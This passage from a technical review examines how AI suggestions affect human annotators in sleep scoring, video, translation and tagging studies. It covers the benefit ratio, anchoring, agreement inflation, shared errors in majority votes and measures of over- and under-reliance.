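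F1 allows a fairer comparison, though the two studies had different rules for matching marks. AJMC's *Deep Learning Model Matches Expert Agreement in Sleep Arousal Scoring* (2026) reports that the ten experts in that study had a median F1 of 0.73, and the AI scored 0.74, against arousals that at least five of the experts agreed on. Kraft and colleagues' participants averaged 0.57 against their consensus, so they probably did disagree more than experts usually do.

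### The benefit ratio

The same gain in F1 means different things for different people. A scorer who is already close to the AI has little to gain from copying it, while a scorer far behind has a lot. The benefit ratio allows for this by comparing each person's gain with the AI's lead over that person:

B = (team F1 − unaided F1) / (AI F1 − unaided F1)

A benefit ratio of 0 means that assistance did not change the person's performance, and a ratio of 1 means that the team did as well as the AI. At 0.5, the team closed half the gap between the person alone and the AI. A ratio above 1 means that the team beat the AI, and a ratio below 0 means that the person did worse with assistance than alone.

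These readings hold only if the AI is better than the unaided person. If the two are equal, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. If the AI is worse, the denominator is negative and the ratio's sign is misleading. Kraft and colleagues therefore use the ratio only when the AI is better.

They report the mean, median and spread of the ratio but do not list all eight values. The last two columns below are a recalculation from their published counts, with the clinic's labels as the standard and an AI F1 of 0.70:

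| Scorer | Marks alone | Marks with AI | F1 alone | F1 with AI | AI's lead | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 133 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 99 | 123 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 124 | 140 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 76 | 112 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 212 | 311 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 95 | 162 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 102 | 119 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
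| 8 | 48 | 132 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

On average, a scorer captured 0.43 of the AI's advantage, a little less than half, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Both figures match the paper's. Individual scorers captured from about a sixth to more than three quarters.

A high ratio does not mean that a scorer's final labels were better than other people's. Scorers 7 and 8 both finished with an F1 of 0.61, but their ratios are 0.36 and 0.78 because scorer 8 started with a much lower F1. Scorer 3 has the lowest ratio but finished with a higher F1 than four others. A high ratio also does not show that a scorer judged the AI's suggestions well. Scorer 5, who added the most marks and relied unusually heavily on the AI, has an ordinary ratio of 0.47.

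Kraft and colleagues point out that the ratios vary much more than the teams' F1 scores, with a standard deviation of 0.18 compared with 0.05. This is partly because the ratios are on a different scale. The AI's lead averages 0.28, so dividing by it makes differences between people's gains look three or four times as large. The gains in F1 have a standard deviation of 0.09.

The ratio is almost useless when the consensus is the standard. Five of the eight scorers were better than the AI by that standard, so the ratio does not apply to them. For the other three, the ratio calculated from the published counts is −0.09 for scorer 2, −0.01 for scorer 5 and 2.7 for scorer 6. Scorer 6's ratio is so large only because the AI's lead over that scorer was 0.03. Scorer 5 captured none of the AI's advantage by this standard, though almost half of it by the other.

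Scorer 8 shows why the restriction matters. Measured against the consensus, this person's F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62 with assistance, while the AI alone scored 0.51. The formula would give a ratio of −1.1, even though the assisted score beat both the unaided score and the AI's, which is complementarity. Scorers 4 and 6 also achieved this against the consensus, though scorer 4 did so by only 0.01. No scorer achieved it against the clinic's labels.

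### How much of the variation is real

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a statistical guide, explains that a ratio can take almost any value when its denominator is noisy and close to zero. In the worst case, averaging many such ratios gives an estimate no better than a single one.

The AI's F1 was only about 0.15 higher than those of scorers 3 and 7, the two best when working alone, so finishing 0.02 higher would have raised either scorer's benefit ratio by about 0.13. The same improvement would have added 0.05 for scorer 8, the weakest alone. Three more correct marks would have raised scorer 3's ratio from 0.16 to 0.25, but scorer 8's only from 0.78 to 0.81.

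Scorer 3's ratio is 0.16 when calculated from the counts, but rounding the F1 scores to two decimals first lowers it to 0.13. Kraft and colleagues put the lower end of the range at 0.10.

Comparing F1 scores is a better way to look for real differences. If all eight scorers had captured the same share of the AI's lead, that share would be 47%, the average gain divided by the average lead. Scorers 1, 4 and 5 finished within 0.01 of the F1 this predicts. Scorer 3 finished 0.05 below it, at 0.57 instead of 0.62, scorer 2 finished 0.09 below, and scorer 8 finished 0.12 above. Scorer 3 has the lowest ratio, but scorer 2 is the stronger example of someone who made little use of the AI, and scorer 8 is the clearest sign that people differed.

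These gaps could be smaller or larger on other nights. Each scorer has only one unaided score and one assisted score, so we can't tell how stable a person's ratio is. Calculating separate ratios for the two recordings would give a first indication, but each scorer also saw different displays on the two, which could affect the ratios.

The group average is more reliable. Researchers who study how people take advice have long used a ratio of the same form, called the weight of advice. It divides how far someone moves towards a piece of advice by how far the advice was from their first estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compares two ways of handling cases where that gap is small. One drops those cases and limits the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. The other pools all the cases and weights each by the square of the gap, so cases with little room to move hardly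 count.

The eight sleep scorers' average ratio of gain to lead is 0.51 when weighted by the squared lead and 0.43 when unweighted. Dividing the average gain by the average lead gives 0.47, so the choice of method matters little. Fieller's method, which Franz describes as the classic solution for ratios, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.64 for this last figure. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the AI's score as exact and covers only variation between people.

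### The starting score counts twice

The unaided F1 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the benefit ratio, so a poor unaided pass makes a scorer look better at using the AI. Suppose a scorer gains 0.13 when the AI leads by 0.28, a ratio of 0.46. If tiredness had lowered the scorer's unaided F1 by 0.05 but left the assisted F1 unchanged, the gain would be 0.18, the lead 0.33, and the ratio 0.55.

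Stroke researchers have argued over the same problem. A proposed rule holds that patients recover a fixed proportion of the function they have lost, and researchers test it by comparing each patient's gain with the room for improvement, which is the maximum score minus the starting score. The benefit ratio uses the same comparison, with the AI's score in place of the maximum. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows that a straight line relating gain to room for improvement has the same content as one relating final score to starting score, and the two slopes always add up to 1.

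Among the sleep scorers, each additional 0.10 of distance behind the AI went with an additional gain of 0.08, a slope of 0.80. Equivalently, a scorer who was 0.10 better alone was only 0.02 better with assistance, a slope of 0.20. These slopes show only that starting scores had little to do with final ones, although the first could be misread as evidence that weak scorers were especially good at using the AI.

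The correlation between unaided F1 and gain is −0.84, which also looks more impressive than it is. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives a formula for such correlations, which can be written as

correlation of start and gain = (kr − 1) / √(1 + k² − 2kr)

where r is the correlation between starting and final scores, and k is the standard deviation of the final scores divided by that of the starting scores. Here r is 0.36 and k is 0.55, which gives −0.84. If the assisted scores had been completely unrelated to the unaided ones, so that r was 0, the formula would give −0.88. Subtracting the starting score is enough to produce a strong negative correlation.

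A fairer check correlates each person's gain with the average of their two scores, which removes the bias toward finding larger gains among low starters. The correlation is −0.56, with a p-value of about 0.15. The same calculation tests whether the two standard deviations differ, so this p-value also applies to the fall in spread from 0.09 to 0.05. Weaker scorers may have gained more, and this may have narrowed the spread, but eight people are too few to establish either.

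Random error can create the same impression. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials of blood-pressure drugs that seemed to work best in patients with the highest initial pressure. Some of those patients happened to have an unusually high first reading, and the pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis. This explanation assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. In the sleep study, people revised their own earlier marks, so an arousal they had missed by chance stayed missed unless they noticed it the second time. This should make the bias smaller than with two separate scorings.

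### A second look without the AI

No one did a second check without the AI's suggestions, which is the largest gap in the design. Anyone who goes through a recording twice will probably find something they missed the first time, and the AI's measured benefit includes all such finds.

The counts suggest that a second look does not fully explain the gain. When scorers worked alone, 54% of their marks matched the clinic's labels. The second check produced a net increase in marks, and 64% of that increase matched, close to the AI's precision of 62%. The added marks therefore resemble the AI's suggestions more than the scorers' earlier marks. But scorers may also have found different kinds of arousals the second time, and only a control group could show how many.

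*Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times* (Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman, 2022) avoided this problem with a different design. Twelve technicians at a Dutch sleep centre marked arousals in five recordings by hand. At least four months later, they scored the same recordings with an algorithm's marks already filled in, without being told that they had seen the recordings before. Average agreement (kappa) rose from 0.58 to 0.65. The technicians were not revising their earlier marks, so a second look at those marks cannot explain the rise. But everyone did the manual scoring first, and their habits may have shifted between the two sessions. Because the experiment measured agreement between technicians, it cannot show whether any of them became more accurate.

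The choice of recordings probably made the AI's lead look larger than it usually is. Kraft and colleagues deliberately chose nights on which the AI did well, so that participants could learn from it. Its F1 was 0.73 and 0.72 over the full length of the two recordings used here, compared with an average of 0.67 and a low of 0.52 across all 14 nights in the test set. Unless human scorers find the harder nights as difficult as the AI does, its lead would be smaller on those nights. For the best scorers it might vanish, and the ratio could not be calculated.

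### Possible reasons for the differences

Kraft and colleagues suggest that interaction design, user training and task complexity may explain why some teams gained more than others. They tested interaction design by varying when the suggestions appeared and which explanations came with them, but did not vary training or compare easy tasks with hard ones.

None of the three can fully explain the differences among these eight people. All of them marked the same two recordings, saw the same display on each, and went through the same training session. A display can still suit one person better than another, and a recording can be harder for someone with less experience, but these effects depend on the scorers themselves, such as how readily they mark a doubtful arousal or how far they trust a suggestion. The random order of the recordings may also have mattered, because some people had already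 used the AI on several recordings when they began a second check, while others were using it for the first time since training.

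## Why assisted annotators agree more, and what the agreement is worth

The sleep scorers' F1 scores were closer together with the AI than without it. People who see the same suggestions tend to label more alike, whether the suggestions are right or wrong. So a narrower spread of scores, or higher agreement on individual labels, is weak evidence that the labels improved.

### How a shared source narrows the spread

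Suppose every annotator moves the same fraction B of the way from their own score to the AI's. B is then the benefit ratio, and

assisted score = (1 − B) × unaided score + B × AI score

The AI's score is the same for everyone, so the last term adds an equal amount to each person's result. Only the differences between the unaided scores remain, and each of them shrinks by the factor 1 − B:

assisted spread = (1 − B) × unaided spread

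The sleep scorers captured 0.43 of the AI's advantage on average, and their unaided spread was 0.09. The formula gives (1 − 0.43) × 0.09 ≈ 0.05, the spread Kraft and colleagues observed with the AI.

The second formula does not include the AI's accuracy. If the AI had scored 0.30 instead of 0.70 and the scorers had followed it just as much, their average F1 would have fallen from 0.42 to 0.37, and the spread would still have narrowed to 0.05.

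The close match is partly luck, because the scorers did not all move by the same fraction. If they had, their ranking would have stayed the same, but scorer 8, the weakest alone, tied for the best result when using the AI. Differences in B also create new differences between people. Given how much the ratios varied, the spread would have been about 0.075 if the ratios had been unrelated to the starting scores. The actual spread was narrower because the two weakest scorers had the two highest ratios.

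Copying affects agreement on individual labels in a similar way. Suppose two annotators working alone give the same label to 70% of items, and each also matches the AI on 70%. Each then copies the AI on a random half of the items. Both copy on a quarter of the items and agree on all of those. They still agree on 70% of the rest, so overall agreement rises to 77.5%, although neither has become better at the task.

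Real annotators rarely copy suggestions so mechanically. An anchored annotator may read the item carefully and change the suggestion, yet still choose an answer closer to it than they would have alone. Counting the suggestions accepted unchanged can therefore miss much of the effect of anchoring.

### Timing and meaning in the video study

Gutiérrez and colleagues set out to separate harmless convergence from anchoring. Each of their 18 annotators labelled five videos with the model's segments already filled in and five from scratch, for a total of 180 sessions. Six annotators labelled each of the 30 videos, on average three with assistance and three without.

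To compare annotators, they divided each video into 25-second stretches and calculated adjusted mutual information. It is 1 when two people divide and label a video in the same way and about 0 when they match no better than chance. They also measured how much annotators varied in the timing of events, the number of segments and the labels they used:

| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between pairs of annotators | 0.62 | 0.67 |
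| Match with the consensus | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Spread of start times | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread of end times | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variance in the number of segments | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| Variety of event labels (entropy) | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Variety of normal/abnormal flags (entropy) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Annotators accepted only 24% of the model's segments unchanged. They moved the boundaries of 65%, relabelled 50%, and split or merged 57%. Gutiérrez and colleagues cautiously conclude that the suggestions mainly gave annotators a starting point for timing that they could edit, and did not greatly reduce the variety in how people interpreted events.

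The entropy figures only weakly support the second half of that conclusion. Entropy here measures the mix of labels in a video after all annotators' labels are pooled, regardless of who gave which label or where in the video. If three annotators all label a quiet street, then a fight, then an arrest, entropy is the same as if each had put those three labels in a different order. Annotators could therefore disagree much less without entropy changing.

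More uniform timing probably doesn't explain the rise in agreement either. The spreads of start and end times fell by 0.3 and 0.9, apparently in seconds, and shifts that small seldom change which label fills most of a 25-second stretch. More likely, assisted annotators picked out the same events or gave them the same labels, and those are the choices that anchoring would harm most.

The match with the consensus can't settle the matter, because the consensus combined assisted and unaided annotations. Another result suggests that annotators moved towards the model. Gutiérrez and colleagues used CLIP, the type of image model behind the suggestions, to measure how distinct the annotators' segments were from one another, and found them more distinct with assistance in 25 of the 30 videos. Annotators also deleted none of the model's segments, so although they edited its proposal, they were still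 working from it.

### Translation errors marked in advance

Research teams compare translation systems by having professional translators mark the errors in each passage and then give it a score from 0 to 100. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 mark likely errors first. Translators could remove, change or add marks, but they chose the score themselves. A second group repeated the assisted round on the same English–German material, and about 30% of the translators redid their own work two months later. The correlations between the two sets of scores were:

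| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Different translators, scores they chose | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Different translators, scores calculated from their marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Same translator after two months, scores they chose | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| Same translator after two months, scores calculated from marks | 0.282 | 0.689 |

The scores calculated from marks were bound to become more alike because everyone started with the same marks. If no one had edited them, the scores would have correlated perfectly. Zouhar and colleagues put more weight on the scores that translators chose themselves, and regard the rise in agreement there as a sign of better quality. But the translators chose those scores just after looking at the same highlighted errors. They ended up with 1.63 marked errors per segment, close to the AI's 1.51 and far above the 0.45 that unaided translators marked, and their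 average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7.

The assisted scores correlated better than the unaided ones with ratings that other experts had given the same translations without AI, which is some independent evidence that the scores improved. Zouhar and colleagues also inserted errors that the AI left unmarked. Assisted translators marked 71% of them, compared with 56% for unaided translators, so they had not stopped reading. But they scored the version with the inserted errors lower than the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for unaided translators.

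Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test at Google, reported in *MQM Re-Annotation*. Professional translators revised error marks from two AI systems without knowing where the marks came from. The researchers used as their standard the marks that other translators had made and then rechecked without AI. Translators who started from the AI's marks came closer to this standard than those who started from nothing in all comparisons but one, which was a tie. Copying the AI's marks could bring translators closer to others who had worked without AI only if those marks contained useful information. The test covered news texts in two language pairs, and both AI systems were reasonably good.

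A second look also helped without AI. When translators revised their own or a colleague's marks, the overlap between different people's marks, measured as character-level F1, rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English–German. Translators who rechecked their own work added marks equal to 30% to 41% of their original total.

The two translation experiments give conflicting evidence about how many errors the AI misses. When the AI had marked no errors in a segment, Zouhar and colleagues' translators left it unchanged 88% of the time, which the researchers took as confirmation that the AI missed little. But Riley and colleagues' translators added between 1.7 and 2 new errors for every one the AI had marked, and one of the two AI systems they worked with was the same GPT-4 tool that Zouhar and colleagues used. Zouhar and colleagues' translators may have added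 so few errors partly because an unmarked segment looked finished.

The method has remained optional. The annotation tool in *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) offers AI-marked errors as one of several ways of working. The best-known yearly comparison of translation systems, at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), has kept to human marking. In the 2025 round, annotators marked the errors themselves, with two annotations per segment (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For 2026, WMT chose to show annotators several translations of the same text side by side (WMT, 2026).

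WMT also uses these human marks to test software that detects translation errors. Zouhar and colleagues advise against using AI-assisted marks for that, because they would favour whichever tool had supplied the suggestions. They could also favour translation systems related to that tool. The GPT-4 tool and the translators who used it both ranked a system based on GPT-4 first. Language models' marks are also not yet interchangeable with people's. On the 2025 WMT data, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that people agreed significantly more with one another than with language models about where the errors were.

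### Subjective tags and inflated model scores

Labels changed the most in the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations. The table shows what share of GPT-4's tags for the New York quotes the crowd also chose. The ranges cover three ways of displaying GPT-4's tags: a plain list, a list that named AI as the source, and highlighted options on the form.

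| Crowdworkers who had to choose the tag | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting had the strongest effect on unanimity, with all five crowdworkers choosing 38% of the tags. People found the suggestions about as helpful whether or not AI was named as the source. A list from another model, Llama 3.1, had a somewhat weaker effect, with a majority of crowdworkers choosing 65% of its tags.

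Some of this movement may be improvement. The crowdworkers had 20 possible tags for each quote and probably overlooked some that applied. With no expert labels to compare against, Schroeder and colleagues could not tell whether the suggestions reminded crowdworkers of tags they had missed or just persuaded them to agree. But the suggestions changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Unaided crowdworkers found only four quotes in which people had based their vaccine decision on data, making data the rarest of the personal motives. With GPT-4's list, crowdworkers found 19, and data tied for second most common.

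Using such labels to evaluate the model that suggested them is circular. If annotators copy a fraction c of the model's labels into the reference standard, and the model matches their own judgement on a share a of the rest, then

measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against unaided labels and 0.79 against assisted ones. If we treat F1 as a rough stand-in for accuracy, the formula gives c = (0.79 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) = 0.60, so the score rose about as much as if the crowd had copied 60% of the labels. Llama's F1 rose from 0.44 against unaided labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, which gives c = 0.63. The rise was larger for some tags, such as the one for trust and rapport with community organisations, where GPT-4's F1 went from 0.28 to 0.82.

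The distortion can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A is right on 75% of items, model B is right on 80%, and the two give the same label 70% of the time. Annotators see A's suggestions, copy 40% of them, and label the remaining items correctly. A's measured accuracy is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%. B's is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 76%, so the worse model appears to be nine points better.

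Similar models may share some of the benefit. Llama had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's tags, compared with 0.44 against those of unaided people. Human tags that have moved towards GPT-4's would therefore probably raise Llama's score too, even if no annotator had seen Llama's output.

### More variety in FrameNet

Pre-annotation seems to have made labels more varied in one experiment with FrameNet, a database that sorts words by the kind of situation, or frame, they bring to mind. "Buy" and "sell", for example, belong to different frames because they describe the same transaction from different sides. Some sentences allow more than one reading, and the project treats such differences as legitimate.

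In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025), five trained annotators labeled 311 sentences from Brazilian television news. They first worked from scratch, then corrected an automatic system's labels on sentences they had not seen. The system alone used an average of 53 different frames per document, unaided annotators used 68, and annotators correcting the system used 81.

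Nearly all of that rise comes from three documents that annotators had left partly blank when working alone. In one of them, they labelled three sentences without assistance and 20 with it, and the number of frames rose from 12 to 83. The other nine documents averaged 76 frames without assistance and 78 with it. The average number of frames per labelled sentence also hardly changed, going from 3.80 to 3.74. The suggestions seem to have led people to label more of the text, as in other tasks where annotators overlook things, rather than to interpret it in more ways.

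We also cannot tell from these counts whether annotators disagreed more or less, since each sentence had only one annotator per round. With assistance, the labels appear to have moved towards the system's. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity to the system's labels was 0.63 for unaided annotations and 0.78 for assisted ones, even though annotators accepted only 7% of the system's labels unchanged and deleted 20%.

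An older FrameNet experiment is more reassuring because it gives some evidence against strong anchoring. According to Belcavello and colleagues, Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder (2009) compared unaided annotators with annotators who corrected either an automatic system's labels or correct labels with mistakes deliberately added. Pre-annotation improved the labels overall, and annotators made the same kinds of mistakes in all three conditions. However, the task was narrower because the word to label was fixed in advance.

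### Shared errors and majority votes

Many projects have several people label each item and keep the most common answer, because unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose three annotators are each right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no items and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

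Suppose an AI then raises each of them to 85%, but all three now make the same mistakes. The vote is then right only 85% of the time, so the final labels are almost five points worse even though every annotator has improved by five points. If their mistakes were independent, the vote would have been right 93.9% of the time.

Annotators usually share only some of their mistakes. If all three annotators accept the same wrong suggestion on 10% of items and make the rest of their mistakes independently, the majority vote is right 89.2% of the time. In this example, the AI no longer improves the majority vote once about two thirds of each person's mistakes are shared.

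Unaided annotators are not fully independent either, because many people can misjudge the same misleading item. Majority voting brought the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' unaided fact-checkers to 80.6%, whereas three raters with the same individual accuracy but unrelated mistakes would have reached about 84%. When annotators already share many mistakes, assistance has less independence to remove. The harm from assistance then depends largely on whether the AI makes mistakes on the same items as they do.

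The experiment by Riley and colleagues shows how a majority vote could keep a wrong suggestion. They planted false errors in places that none of three translators had marked, mixed in with real marks. Translators kept 13% of the false errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one translator kept 79%. If three people each kept a planted error a quarter of the time, independently of one another, at least two would keep it in about 16% of cases. Without the suggestions, the majority would have left all of those places unmarked.

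Shared mistakes are also harder to find. Many projects have a third person review the items on which two annotators disagree. Two independent annotators who are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no items disagree on 32% of them and are both wrong on only 4%, so reviewing the disagreements covers most of the mistakes. Two annotators who are each 85% accurate but make identical mistakes never disagree, so their kappa is 1 and nobody reviews the 15% of items they both get wrong.

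### Noise and real differences of judgement

Higher agreement is an improvement when it replaces arbitrary variation. Two people may see the same event in a video and mark its start a second apart for no particular reason, so nothing of value is lost if they use a common starting point. But if the annotators had different and defensible views of what they saw, higher agreement removes useful information.

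One way to tell these cases apart is to have people label the same items again after a long gap, without assistance. If their new labels differ from their old ones as much as from other people's, most of the disagreement is noise, and assistance has few stable personal standards to erase. This seems true of the unaided translators in the 2024 experiment by Zouhar and colleagues. Their scores correlated at only 0.22 with their own scores from two months earlier, compared with 0.38 between different translators.

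When Riley and colleagues' translators revised their own marks, they kept 81% to 83% of them unchanged, but they kept only 62% to 67% of another translator's. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in what each translator counts as an error, although people may also defend marks they remember making.

Projects can reduce noise without giving everyone the same AI suggestions. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the side-by-side method that WMT adopted for 2026. In a small trial, annotators first kept scoring one translation at a time but were given clearer instructions, a tutorial and a description of what each range of scores means. The average gap between two people's scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points out of 100. In a larger trial with a different group, showing three translations together instead of one reduced the gap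 from 20.0 to 17.0 points and the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds, but individual annotators did not become more consistent with themselves. The annotators still found the errors themselves, so a model's mistakes could not affect the labels.

For subjective tasks, a project may need to record the differences between annotators. Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that whether behaviour in a surveillance video looks abnormal depends on the context and the community judging it. They recommend keeping each annotator's labels and edits instead of only the final consensus. This preserves any disagreement that remains after annotators see the AI's suggestions, but if a suggestion persuades someone immediately, the records don't show what they would have chosen without it. Finding that out requires a separate group to label the same items unaided.

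## Differences between annotators: skill, attitudes and reliance

Two annotators who are equally accurate alone can differ widely in accuracy after seeing the same AI suggestions, if one accepts right and wrong suggestions alike and the other rejects most of the wrong ones. Attitudes to AI are somewhat related to how well annotators use it, but years of experience and unaided skill were poor predictors in a study of 140 radiologists.

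### Three ways to use the same suggestions

Suppose annotators X, Y and Z each label 70 of 100 yes-or-no items correctly when working alone. An AI labels 80 correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Each annotator then disagrees with the AI on 38 items. The AI is right on 24 of these and the annotator on the other 14.

Annotator X accepts all 38 of the AI's suggestions. Annotator Y accepts 24 but can't tell the good ones from the bad. Annotator Z also accepts 24, but only after checking, and so avoids most of the AI's mistakes.

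| | Correct suggestions accepted (of 24) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 14) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 24 | 14 | 80% |
| Y | 15 | 9 | 76% |
| Z | 20 | 4 | 86% |

Annotators Y and Z defer to the AI equally often, but their final scores differ by ten points. Y would have scored higher by accepting every AI suggestion, and only Z scores higher than the AI alone.

Z's approach works only if the AI's mistakes have a recognisable feature. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that nobody can filter out mistakes that are random. The best policy is then to always follow the AI if it is more accurate on average than the annotator, and never to follow it if it is less accurate.

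### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance separately

An acceptance rate cannot distinguish Y from Z, and the share of correct suggestions that an annotator follows does so poorly. Y ends up with the right answer on 71 of the 80 items that the AI labels correctly, but would have got 56 of them right alone, so the high share is weak evidence that Y uses the AI well.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer before they see the AI's, and count only the items on which the two differ. They use two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). With the definitions that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, the formulas are:

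RAIR = items where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person's final answer was right / all items where the person was wrong and the AI was right

RSR = items where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person's final answer was right / all items where the person was right and the AI was wrong

A low RAIR means under-reliance, and a low RSR means over-reliance. Z has a RAIR of 20/24 = 0.83 and an RSR of 10/14 = 0.71. On yes-or-no items, the two measures also determine how much accuracy changes, provided people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it:

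change in accuracy = RAIR × (share where only the AI was right) − (1 − RSR) × (share where only the person was right)

For Z this is 0.83 × 24% − 0.29 × 14%, or a gain of 16 points.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than people who saw feature-based ones, meaning they took more of the AI's good advice. But they had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation, meaning they also took more of its bad advice. A single reliance score would have hidden one of these effects.

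People often follow wrong AI advice. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode it only about 40% of the time, whether or not the AI gave an explanation.

Assessing one person with these measures takes a lot of data. If an annotator is right on 70% of items and an AI on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about seven items in 100 count towards RSR, so a single item changes the score by about 0.14. Asking annotators to answer first also turns the task into a second check of their own answers, so the result may not apply to annotators who see suggestions from the start.

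### How often people defer and how well they choose

RSR judges each decision in hindsight. An annotator who accepts a suggestion from an AI that is right nine times in ten may have made a sensible choice, but if the suggestion turns out to be wrong, it counts as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people defer to an AI from how well they choose when to do so. They define the reliance level as a probability:

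reliance level = P(final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right. Four scores go into the comparison:

- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- R₀ is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher.
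- Rₘ is the ideal decision-maker's score when forced to defer exactly as often as the person did.
- S is the score that the person actually achieved with the AI.

The shortfall R − S then splits into two parts, both measured against the most that combining the two answers could add:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − S) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the cost of deferring too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the cost of deferring on the wrong items. If the ideal decision-maker in the example could always tell who was right, R would be 94, and R₀ is the AI's 80. The results for the three annotators are:

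| | RAIR | RSR | Reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Y | 0.63 | 0.36 | 63% | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| Z | 0.83 | 0.71 | 63% | 0.00 | 0.57 |

Y's case looks contradictory under the usual definitions, because Y does worse than the AI, which suggests under-reliance, but also accepts most of its wrong suggestions, which is over-reliance. By Guo and colleagues' measures, Y defers to the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker would, but on the wrong items.

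In practice, nobody can always tell who is right, so R is below 94 and has to be estimated. Guo and colleagues calculated an upper bound by treating the observed data as if they revealed the right choice for every case, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases together.

They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants deferred more often than the ideal decision-maker, but this caused very little of their loss. Almost all of it came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Persuading them to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little unless they had also become better at spotting its mistakes.

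The result was different when Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which an AI that was much more accurate than the participants helped them spot fake hotel reviews. Even the ideal decision-maker gained only slightly from considering the person's answer as well as the AI's, so accepting all of the AI's answers is close to the best policy in a task like that.

### Scorer 5

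Scorer 5 in the sleep study accepted nearly all the suggestions, while scorers 2 and 6 treated the same suggestions differently. The figures below are recalculated from the counts that Kraft and colleagues published for the second check, with the scorers' consensus as the standard. The changes are net of any marks the scorers deleted.

| Scorer | Marks alone | Consensus arousals missed alone | Of those, found with AI | False marks added | F1 alone | F1 with AI |
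|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 36 | 5 | 19 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 212 | 20 | 19 | 80 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 95 | 35 | 26 | 41 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Scorers 2 and 6 were almost equal when working alone, in both number of marks and F1. With the AI, scorer 6 marked most of the arousals they had missed, while scorer 2 marked few. A larger share of scorer 6's new marks was also correct (39% against 21%), but scorer 2 made only 24 new marks, so this difference could be chance. Scorer 5 ended up marking 75 of the 76 consensus arousals, but also added 80 false marks to the 156 they already had.

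On the recording where black-box suggestions were available from the start, Scorer 5 looked only at the places the AI had highlighted, accepted nearly all of them, and finished in five minutes, when the median was 18. Scorer 5 got the best result of all eight scorers on the measure used, which compared the total number of arousals with the clinic's total. Doctors often work from that total, but it doesn't show whether the individual marks are right.

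Kraft and colleagues attribute this success to the AI's strong performance on the recording, where its F1 was 0.74. But the AI did just as well (0.75) on the recording for the black-box second check, where scorer 5 marked far too many arousals. How scorer 5 used the AI's marks probably mattered as much. In the second check, scorer 5 added them to an already long list, whereas with suggestions from the start, they largely replaced that list. Scorer 5 also had an easier comparison with the other scorers, because teams in this condition typically counted about 43% fewer arousals than the clinic had.

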